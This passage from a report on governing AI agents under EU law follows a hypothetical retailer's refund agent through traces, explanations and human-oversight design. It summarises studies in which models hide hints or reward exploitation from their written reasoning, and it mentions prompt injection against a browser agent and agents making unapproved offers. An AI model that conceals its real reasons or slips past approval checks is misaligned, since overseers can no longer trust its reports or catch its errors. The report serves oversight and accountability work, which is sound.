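Employees who use an agent in their own work need the same information in more detail, along with training on how agents fail. Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, describes its approach in IMDA's framework. Its employees see a notice whenever they use an agent in Slack or Microsoft Teams, and factsheets list what each agent can and can't do. For example, an agent may review candidates against a job's requirements and summarise their profiles, but it can't decide whom to hire or promote, or start changes to workers' records.

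A list of things an agent can't do is useful because staff can report it if the agent does one of them. But after the SCHUFA judgment, telling people that an agent doesn't make hiring decisions is reassuring only if recruiters don't simply follow its recommendations.

The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as requests for authorisation. This includes cases where an agent relies on another AI system's output. When the refund agent asks a clerk to approve a £400 refund, the clerk should be able to see that a model judged the item to be broken and that no colleague has looked at it.

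### What the retailer needs from its vendor

The retailer can't write an accurate notice without knowing how its agent behaves. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. This requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment. The vendor of a recruitment agent would have to state the agent's purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and security, and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the vendor would also have to report how well the agent performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must explain how to oversee and maintain the agent, interpret its output and collect its logs.

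A retailer using such an agent would also have to tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Commission allows one notice to cover both this and the Article 50 disclosure.

Article 13 is harder to apply to an agent than to a credit model. An accuracy figure applies to the agent as the vendor tested it, but the retailer may since have added web search or turned on memory. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties that rely on provider disclosure don't adequately address responsibility spread across several companies.

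Because the refund agent isn't high-risk, Article 13 doesn't apply, and the retailer has to get information about the agent through its contract with the vendor. The retailer should ask which model version and tools the vendor tested, what went wrong in the tests, and whether anyone outside the vendor's company checked the results.

### What developers publish

A retailer comparing products will find little of this information published. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They chose general-purpose products that people can use without programming: 12 chat applications, 13 platforms for business workflows, and five agents that operate a browser or device. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields using public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. They gave the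 companies four weeks to correct the results but received substantive comments on only four agents.

The Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. It documented outside tests for three agents, all made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Only four agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had a safety report on the agent itself as well as the underlying model. (A case study in the same paper counts only two such reports.) By comparison, developers had published capability test scores for nine agents.

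Business platforms, the category closest to the retailer's agent, had the largest gaps. Two thirds of their safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI. The business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. Article 50 has since placed that duty on providers, so practice may have improved.

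Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index from public documents and didn't test any agents, so it can't show how an agent behaves. An empty field means they found no public information. The developer may have done no tests, or may have tested thoroughly and shared the results only with customers. A completed field can also reassure readers too much. For example, HubSpot names the firm that tried to break into its agents but doesn't publish the method or results. The Index also leaves out specialised products, so the refund agent's vendor would probably not appear in it. A gap in the public record is a good reason to question the vendor, but it doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe.

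### When the other party is a website or another agent

Article 50(1) protects people, so it doesn't cover background calls between AI systems if the outputs aren't meant to reach a person. If the refund agent checks a courier's delivery page, the courier has no right under this article to know that an agent checked it. But if a customer's own agent sends the complaint, the refund agent's reply is still meant for the customer, so the retailer should keep the label.

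Website operators may have good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is an agent. An agent can send far more requests than a person, and an online shop may want to check that the account holder authorised a purchase. Developers and regulators have several ways to identify agents.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Each request includes a line of text naming the software | Anyone can change the text |
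| Published network addresses | The developer lists the addresses its agent uses, and the website checks for a match | Doesn't suit agents that run on users' own computers |
| Signed requests | The agent adds a digital signature, which the website checks against the developer's public key | Shows which agent sent the request, but not who authorised it |
| Digital identity wallet | The wallet holds verifiable statements about the agent's identity and permissions | The EU's version for businesses is still a proposal |

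In the Index, only seven agents had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser, which made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The Commission mentions wallets in its guidelines as a secure way to identify agents. A wallet could show a website what the agent is and what it has permission to do.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

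Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over a shopping agent that didn't identify itself. The agent is an optional assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for its user. According to the Ninth Circuit's 4 August appeal ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity released the browser without a user-agent string that would have revealed when the assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

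Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, so Perplexity itself was entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that the customer was the one using Amazon, much like someone whose browser fills in their address at checkout. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

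A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred Perplexity's agents from its systems. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order and then overturned it in August. It concluded that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, and noted that Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ruling sent the case back to the district court, and Perplexity's assistant can shop on Amazon in the meantime.

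The appeal didn't settle whether agents should identify themselves. The judges considered only an early injunction under two hacking laws, and they might reach a different result for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts websites directly. Their reasoning is also less helpful to a business that sends its own agent to a website, because the business is then the user.

Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing when software is operating a customer's account. Security researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious web page could give commands to Comet's assistant, so a shop might reasonably want extra checks on purchases the assistant makes. But a dominant shop could also use identification to keep out rival agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly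 limit development of a nascent technology".

If websites can block any agent that identifies itself, developers have an incentive to disguise their agents. A requirement for agents to identify themselves would therefore work better alongside some limit on when large platforms can refuse an agent that a customer has authorised. The retailer has no such reason to disguise its agent, which should identify itself to the courier's website. If the courier blocks it, the retailer can ask for permission or for another way to get the delivery data.

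## Reconstructing what the agent did and explaining why

The notice on the agent's emails describes what the agent can do in general, but when a refund goes wrong, the customer and the retailer will want to know what the agent did in that case, why, and whether it would do the same again. Each question needs different evidence, though people tend to group all three under explainability. A good record shows what the agent did. Nobody can yet fully establish why a language model chose one action over another, though partial answers are possible. To find out whether the agent would repeat a mistake, the retailer has to run the same case many times.

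### What a trace should contain

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and approvals in one task. If the retailer kept only the emails, an investigator would see the complaint and the refund confirmation but none of the steps in between. A usable trace for the refund agent would contain at least the following.

| What to record | Example | What an investigator can't tell without it |
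|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's email and photograph | What the customer asked for |
| Retrieved data | The orders, policies and past notes that the agent read | Whether a bad decision came from bad information |
| Tool calls with their parameters | A payment request with its order number and amount | Whether the agent or the payment system made the mistake |
| Results | "Paid", or an error message | Whether the agent carried on after something failed |
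| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use that day | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Approvals | Who approved what, and when | Whether a person made the decision |
| Identity | The agent's own identity, and the person or department it acted for | Who authorised the action |

An action's parameters are easy to leave out of a log, but an entry that reads "refund issued" is nearly useless if the dispute is about which order the agent refunded. The AEPD also wants organisations to record the settings that control randomness in the model's output, and to protect the integrity of their records so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

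Other companies' systems will hold some of this information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that someone else may control the logs a supervisor needs. The refund agent's vendor knows which version of the instructions was running, and perhaps only the model's owner knows whether the model changed overnight. The retailer's contract should therefore entitle it to the complete trace for any complaint, in a form its staff can read.

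The retailer can check its traces by picking a closed complaint at random and giving the trace to someone who wasn't involved in the case. That person should be able to tell which order the agent refunded, on what evidence, under which version and with whose approval. If they have to guess or call the vendor, the trace is incomplete. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include how complete each run's record is, alongside the usual success rates.

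### Finding the step that failed

Suppose Ms Reid has bought two lamps from the retailer, and the cheaper one arrives with a cracked base. The agent refunds the more expensive one. A shortened trace might look like this.

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received an email | "My lamp came with a cracked base", with no order number |
| 2 | Looked up the customer's lamp orders | Order 4471, floor lamp, £48; order 4502, table lamp, £22 |
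| 3 | Saved a working note | "Complaint concerns order 4471" |
| 4 | Asked for a photograph | The customer sent one |
| 5 | Analysed the photograph | "Table lamp, cracked base" |
| 6 | Checked the returns period for order 4471 | Within the period |
| 7 | Requested a payment of £48 for order 4471 | Paid |
| 8 | Emailed a confirmation | Sent |

The money left at step 7, but the payment tool worked correctly. The investigator should work backwards from the payment to the earliest step that the evidence at the time didn't support. The order number in step 7 came from the note in step 3, where the task failed. The lookup in step 2 had returned two lamps, and nothing in the email favoured either, so the agent should have asked Ms Reid which one she meant. The photograph in step 5 gave the agent a chance to notice the mistake, but the agent missed it.

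This matters because tightening the payment tool, the obvious remedy, wouldn't have helped. The refund was under the £50 limit, for a real order, and to the right customer's card. A better remedy is to make the agent ask whenever a lookup returns more than one match, and to block payment if the item in the photograph isn't the item in the order.

Losing track of the facts like this may be a common cause of failure. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, studied traces from an agent that attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. A second model read each trace, without knowing the outcome, and marked what the agent had done wrong. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs where it had lost track of the situation, compared with 73.5% of the others. But faulty tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agent could recover from them. The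 sample is small, and the paper's tables imply different numbers of successful runs (28 in one, 31 in another), so these percentages are rough.

The trace still doesn't show why the agent chose order 4471. It may have picked the first order on the list, the more expensive one, or the one whose description happened to resemble the email.

### Logging duties and data minimisation

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as the recruitment agent. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

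Article 12 lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't specify whether an agent's log must include retrieved data or the parameters of tool calls. The vendor of a recruitment agent could record only when each task started and ended and argue that it had complied, although such a log would be of little use for identifying risks. A deployer that wants a usable log should specify the contents itself.

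The AI Act does not require the retailer to log what the refund agent does. The retailer still needs records under the GDPR, because it must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. But the GDPR also requires it to keep no more data than necessary. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* calls this a paradox, since the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. Its example is a medical agent that must be auditable because its mistakes could be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

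Agents make the problem worse because a model usually receives the earlier part of the task again at each step. A log of everything sent to the model might therefore hold a dozen copies of the email in which a customer mentions a bad back. Logs also reveal a lot about employees, such as how many refunds each clerk approves in an hour. The AEPD advises organisations to record only what they need for traceability and security, replace names with codes, and set expiry dates.

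Dividing the log into layers is one way to reduce the conflict. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists it as a promising research direction. The refund agent's log could have these layers:

| Layer | Contents | Who can open it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Times, tools, order number, amount, versions, approver and outcome | Managers and auditors | As long as someone could bring a claim |
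| Evidence | Emails, photographs and retrieved data | Staff investigating that complaint | Until the time to challenge the decision has passed |
| Model text | Working notes and written reasoning | Engineers investigating a fault | A few weeks, or longer if there is a dispute |

Even the outline is personal data, because the order number links it to a customer. If the retailer deletes the evidence too early, it can still show that it paid £48 for order 4471, but it can't rerun the case to see what went wrong. It should therefore suspend deletion as soon as a customer disputes a decision or staff discover a fault.

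*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* proposes judging a logging system by whether customers, regulators, courts and others can get answers to the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. An auditor checking that staff approved all refunds over £50 should need only the log's outline. If the auditor has to open customers' emails to find the approvals, the retailer has divided the log badly.

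### Why feature attribution explains so little

The best-known explanation methods were designed for models that make one prediction at a time. Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the result. For a credit score, it might show that an applicant's debts lowered the score by 40 points and a steady income raised it by 25. Two popular versions are LIME, which fits a simple model to cases close to the one in question, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the inputs.

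These methods can work well for single predictions. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise advertisements for IT jobs, and the ranking of the most influential words changed little when they altered the input slightly. The correlation between rankings was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.61 for a small neural network doing the same job.

Each choice an agent makes becomes part of the input to the next. If the retailer applied SHAP to the payment in Ms Reid's case, it would probably find that the working note naming order 4471 had the most influence. That wouldn't help, because the retailer needs to know how the wrong number got into the note. An investigator could analyse step 3 in the same way, but only after using the trace to identify it as the problem. Even then, a list of influential words would leave out the agent's alternatives, such as asking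 the customer.

Chaduvula and colleagues also applied SHAP to whole runs. They reduced each airline task to six yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent had kept track of the situation, and trained a small model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked following the user's intent as the most important feature and keeping track of the situation as the second. A developer could use this ranking to decide what to improve, but a customer couldn't use it to find out which step went wrong in their own case.

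Better methods may be coming. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods that link an agent's action to earlier instructions, tool results or memories. For now, if a vendor offers a SHAP chart to explain what its agent did, the retailer should ask for the trace instead.

### What the agent's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In Ms Reid's case, it might read: "The customer reports a cracked base. The floor lamp order matches, so I will refund £48." This reasoning may leave out things that influenced the decision. It is still tempting to use as an explanation because it is in plain language, covers every step, and resembles what a clerk would say. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the result.

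The best-known test comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six types of hint included an expert's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers assumed the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a further experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

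Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and got higher figures. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young used more explicit hints and judged the answers differently, and the model itself may have changed, so the higher score doesn't show that it improved. When Young classified the same cases with another method, the average rose to 82.6%. The original 25% and 39% are therefore poor estimates of how current models behave, but models still sometimes fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. Even the best model in Young's test left it out in about a tenth of cases.

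In Young's study, models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, at 35.5%. The refund agent is in a similar position when it reads notes on its past refusals, so its reasoning might not mention a precedent it followed. Models also mentioned hints far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, at roughly 29% against 88% on a crude keyword count. If the retailer asks the agent to explain a refusal in its email, the customer may get an even less complete account than the engineers have.

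An agent's explanation may also omit the influence of information it got through a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them signs of a person's preferences, such as their political leanings, either in the user's message or in the same words from a tool. All 15 were more likely to follow the preference without saying so when it came from a tool, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. The refund agent gets its orders, policies and past notes through tools, so this test is closer to its normal work than a multiple-choice hint is. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves and the tasks concerned opinions instead of refunds.

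Telling the models to name their sources narrowed the difference in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the difference shrank only because the models became less open about information in the user's message. So a vendor can't fix the problem just by adding "explain your reasoning honestly" to the prompt.

Some of the apparent unfaithfulness may come from how researchers measure it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured mismatch between agents' stated and actual decisions varied tenfold, depending on how the researchers extracted the stated decision from the text. The agents generally did what they said they would, but drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without artificial hints, though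 less of it in models trained to reason.

None of this makes written reasoning worthless. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror everything inside the model. Young's own results give this some support, because the models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules. They acknowledged using a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases. Gema and colleagues are less encouraging. They had another model read transcripts and judge whether an answer had followed a hidden preference. Giving it the written reasoning as well as the answer improved its accuracy only slightly, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. (A weaker model gained a little in both situations.)

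Investigators can reasonably treat what the agent's reasoning mentions as a lead and draw no conclusion from what it omits. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing each stated intention with the matching tool call and result. If the agent wrote that Ms Reid had "only one lamp order", the investigator would quickly find the error by checking the lookup in step 2. If its reasoning never mentioned her age, her age could still have had an effect.

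### Whether the agent would do it again

If the retailer reruns Ms Reid's complaint and the agent asks her which lamp she means, the fault may still be there, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. The AEPD contrasts this with classical machine learning, where the same input gives the same output as long as the organisation controls the model and its data. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and one different word, or a slow reply from an outside service, can lead the agent to a different plan. Its memory and the information it looks up may also have changed since the first run.

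This makes audits less reliable. The AEPD says checks before release become fragile, because over time the same input can produce very different sequences of actions. Mistakes are also harder to fix if nobody can reproduce them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that developers may not know whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance or something in the agent's surroundings.

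An auditor also has to examine the steps an agent took, as well as the outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agents that consistently reach the same result from agents that take similar steps to get there, and notes that varying steps complicate compliance audits. The refund agent might pay the right amount on both Monday and Tuesday, but read one order the first time and ten years of purchases the second. A test that checked only the refund would miss the privacy problem of reading so much of the customer's history.

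Even the strongest agents are still often inconsistent. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work. The best one, using OpenAI's Astra 6.2, attempted 94 tasks three times each. It solved 84% of them at least once but only 50% every time. It solved the other 32 tasks on some runs but not others, and for half of those, a failed run included something the agent was not supposed to do, such as making an unapproved offer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in different tasks. Of the 24 tasks that an agent passed at least once in five attempts, it passed only 12 every time. Most tasks in that study got almost the same score on each attempt, but a minority varied a great deal. The retailer's agent may likewise handle most complaints consistently but be erratic with a few types, such as those involving two similar orders.

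To investigate a fault, the retailer can replay the case. The AEPD recommends recording the inputs, the data passed between steps and the randomness settings, so that someone can feed them back into the agent. The replay should use the recorded tool results and a dummy payment tool, so that it doesn't send Ms Reid another refund.

Replays can also help explain why the agent made its choice. Suppose it picks order 4471 in 19 of 20 replays. The retailer then reverses the list, so that order 4502 comes first, and the agent picks 4502 in 18 of 20. That would be strong evidence that the agent tends to choose whichever order is first, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. The retailer could test price or wording the same way, changing one thing at a time.

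The number of replays matters most when a fault is rare. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of runs, a single replay has a 95% chance of not showing it. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 runs and reaches 95% at 59 runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly. Clean replays are evidence only about the version of the agent tested, so the retailer needs to repeat them after an update to the model or its instructions.

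### What the law requires the retailer to explain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the assessment behind the refusal.

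The court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form they can easily understand, so that they can challenge the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The company must meet this standard even when the system is complex. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

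A company also can't withhold all explanation just by claiming a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The refund agent's vendor may regard its instructions to the model as confidential, so the retailer's contract with the vendor should allow the retailer to disclose them when the law requires.

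Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on output from most Annex III high-risk systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 can matter when a human makes the final decision, which may take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A rejected applicant could use it against the retailer even if a recruiter had carefully reviewed the agent's shortlist. The retailer should be ready to answer such requests by 2 December 2027 at the latest, when the other duties for recruitment systems start.

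#### Whether a trace and stated rules are enough

A raw trace would fail the court's test because the court rejected that kind of step-by-step description. The agent's written reasoning is easier to read, but if it is unfaithful, it describes a procedure that the agent didn't apply. Dun & Bradstreet's claim about equal weighting seems to have had the same fault. A list of the retailer's rules is no better by itself, since the agent may have ignored them.

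Together, a trace and a set of stated rules can be enough if the rules really determine the result. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp that they simply don't like. The retailer could write:

> We can't refund this lamp because we accept unwanted items for only 60 days after delivery. The courier delivered yours on 2 March and you wrote to us on 20 May, 79 days later. If you had written by 1 May, we would have refunded it. If the delivery date is wrong, you can send us the courier's message and a member of staff will check.

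The principle comes from the rule, and the trace contains the dates and shows that the system applied the rule. The customer therefore knows which fact to dispute. If ordinary code compares the dates, the statement about 1 May is certain to be true. If the model decides, the retailer should test that statement by replaying the case with an earlier date. The legal right to an explanation may not cover a refusal this mechanical, but the retailer should explain it anyway, because customers need to know why they were refused in order to use their consumer rights.

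A trace and a rule explain much less when the model has exercised judgement. If the agent refuses a refund because a customer's story seems dishonest, the trace shows what the agent read but not how much each detail affected the decision. A rule such as "refuse dishonest claims" adds almost nothing to the explanation. The retailer can make decisions easier to explain by having the model answer narrow factual questions, such as whether the photograph shows a crack, and having code apply the rules to the answers. A customer can then dispute the finding about the crack without understanding the model.

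This is harder for the recruitment agent, because suitability for a job can't be reduced to a few yes-or-no questions. The retailer could have the agent score each applicant separately on published criteria, quote the evidence for each score, and use a fixed formula to combine them. An applicant could then learn that they weren't shortlisted because the agent found no evidence that they had managed stock, and point to the line in their CV that it missed. The scores would still depend on the model's judgement, so the retailer should also use replays to check that they are stable and don't change with an applicant's name or age. If the agent simply reads 200 applications and returns a ranking, the retailer probably can't give an explanation that meets either law, even with a complete trace.

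## Designing human oversight that works

By the time the retailer explains a refund, the money has gone. Human oversight should let someone change the outcome before then. That person has to see the right cases, have time to think about them and recognise when the agent is wrong. Recent evidence suggests that people who approve an agent's actions all day mostly click "yes", even when the agent is about to do damage.

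### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
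- stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles, because providers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't clearly have to carry them out. That may be too pessimistic, since the provider's instructions have to cover oversight and deployers have to follow them. A company that ignored the instructions would probably be breaking the Act. The gap is more serious if the instructions are vague.

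Like the other high-risk duties, these will apply to the recruitment agent, not the refund agent, but they are still a useful check on the refund agent's design. For example, a stop button that only shuts down the model could leave a payment half finished. A better one would disable the payment tool and outgoing email, then move every open complaint to a staff queue.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

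| Method | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Says yes or no every time the agent wants to act | Takes a lot of time, and attention fades |
| Approval at checkpoints | Decides only at points where the agent must stop | Misses errors everywhere else |
| Live supervision | Watches the agent work and can step in | Has to notice the problem in time |
| Later audit | Reviews finished cases or overall results | Finds harm after it has happened |

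The usual names for these methods are confusing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a human "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor and handle exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review overall performance. Vendors may also say "human in the loop" when the agent only occasionally stops for approval, so a retailer should ask which actions require it.

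*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also points out that all three arrangements were meant for a classifier, whose output goes to a human. An auditor needs a record of an agent's actions instead of its predictions, and the refund agent's traces provide that record.

### How much the staff can review

Approving each of the refund agent's 12,000 daily actions would take 100 hours at 30 seconds per action. This would require more than 14 clerks, if each can concentrate for seven hours a day. The approvals would take six minutes per complaint, and an experienced clerk could probably settle many lamp complaints by hand in that time. Most of the approvals would be for harmless steps such as looking up an order.

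Suppose the retailer instead has staff review only large refunds, about 50 a day. At three minutes each, the reviews take two and a half hours a day. The clerk has six times as long for each decision and spends none of it looking up orders.

But the other 11,950 actions now take effect without review. Ms Reid's £48 refund for the wrong lamp would go through because it is under the £50 limit. An email that mentions another customer's hospital stay would also go through, as would a search through ten years of someone's orders. This design also misses wrongful refusals, because they never appear as payments.

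The retailer has already decided that a person must approve refusals. If the agent proposes 100 refusals a day, reviewing them at three minutes each adds five hours. The retailer could also audit 40 randomly chosen closed complaints a day at six minutes each, which adds four hours. The total is then eleven and a half hours a day, less than two clerks' working time.

The random audit matters because it covers cases that nobody thought were risky. In five days it would include 200 complaints. If a fault affects 1% of complaints, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one affected case. If the auditor recognises the fault only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to about 63%. The audit can't recover refunds already paid, but it can stop the agent from repeating the mistake for months.

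### Choosing the checkpoints

IMDA suggests four kinds of checkpoint.

| Kind of action | IMDA's examples | Examples for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; making a final decision in healthcare or law | Refusing a claim; recording a suspicion of fraud |
| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently; sending messages; making payments | Refunding more than £50; sending an email that departs from standard wording |
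| Atypical | Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Taking 40 actions over a complaint instead of 12; paying a customer's third refund in a month |
| User-defined | Making a purchase above an amount the user has set | Refunding a product that the finance team wants to watch |

The £50 threshold spares staff from approving most refunds. But the agent also emails the customer about twice per complaint, and nobody can unsend those emails. Approving 2,000 emails a day at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. Staff can avoid most of this work by approving the standard emails once, as templates, and letting code fill in the order number and amount.

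General statistics about agents can understate this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent that writes to customers all day takes irreversible actions.

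Atypical actions are the hardest to define, because the retailer first needs to know what is normal. Automated monitoring can establish this, and can also trigger a checkpoint when an agent tries something the written rules don't cover.

#### Putting a checkpoint in the right place

A checkpoint can come too late to be useful. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents used in drug development, lists poorly positioned approval gates, workload and incomplete information among the things that weaken human review. A clerk reviewing Ms Reid's refund just before payment would have seen a real order, the right customer and a photograph of a cracked lamp, and might well have approved the refund. The checkpoint should have come several steps earlier, when the agent chose between her two lamps.

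Agents sometimes stop on their own. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warned that Claude may not stop at the right moments. So the retailer shouldn't depend on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty.

#### CodeBuddy's permissions

The Chinese technology company Tencent describes a more detailed set of checkpoints in IMDA's framework. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code. CodeBuddy's default permissions depend on the type of action.

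| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for that session |
| Running shell commands, which can control the whole computer | Approval, which then lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Making network requests | Approval |
| Using outside tools | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when the user first connects a server |

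Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might let the agent edit files freely in a prototype with no access to live systems, while a project that holds passwords or customer data would need stricter rules. CodeBuddy also checks for suspicious changes to commands that a user has already approved. If a developer allows a command that fetches documentation and the agent later adds an instruction to write a file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

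Permission to edit a file expires with the session, but permission to run a shell command doesn't, which is strange because a shell command can do far more damage. The check for suspicious commands reduces this risk, but only if it recognises the danger. Permanent permissions also tend to accumulate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line in June had created a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

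The retailer can avoid this by making every standing permission expire. If a manager lets the agent refund a faulty batch of lamps up to £80 without approval, the permission should end once that batch has been dealt with.

### Asking for approval

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and putting them in context, with the risk made clear. A long log would be hard to digest, but a request can also be too short. A clerk could learn very little from this one:

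> Approve refund_payment(order=5120, amount=400.00)? Confidence: 94%

A better request would be:

> **Should we refund the full £400 price of an armchair with a broken leg?** The courier delivered order 5120 on 12 May, and the customer wrote to us on 15 May. This would be the customer's third refund this year. An AI model judged from the photograph that the leg had snapped, and no colleague has checked this. We probably can't recover the money once it's paid. Please open the photograph, then approve the refund, change the amount, ask the customer a question or pass this to a manager.

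Ordinary code should fill in the dates, prices and past refunds directly from the order system. If the agent wrote the whole request, it could repeat its own mistake in a confident summary, as it did in the working note about Ms Reid's lamp. An attacker who had taken control of the agent could also use the summary to persuade the clerk. CodeBuddy has a similar weakness. It explains complicated commands in plain language, such as by saying that a backup won't modify the original database. This helps users who can't read the command, but they also can't tell whether the explanation is correct.

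IMDA suggests that a request could include a confidence score. The retailer should first check that the agent is right more often when the score is high. Otherwise, a score of 94% could lead a reviewer to skip the photograph without good reason.

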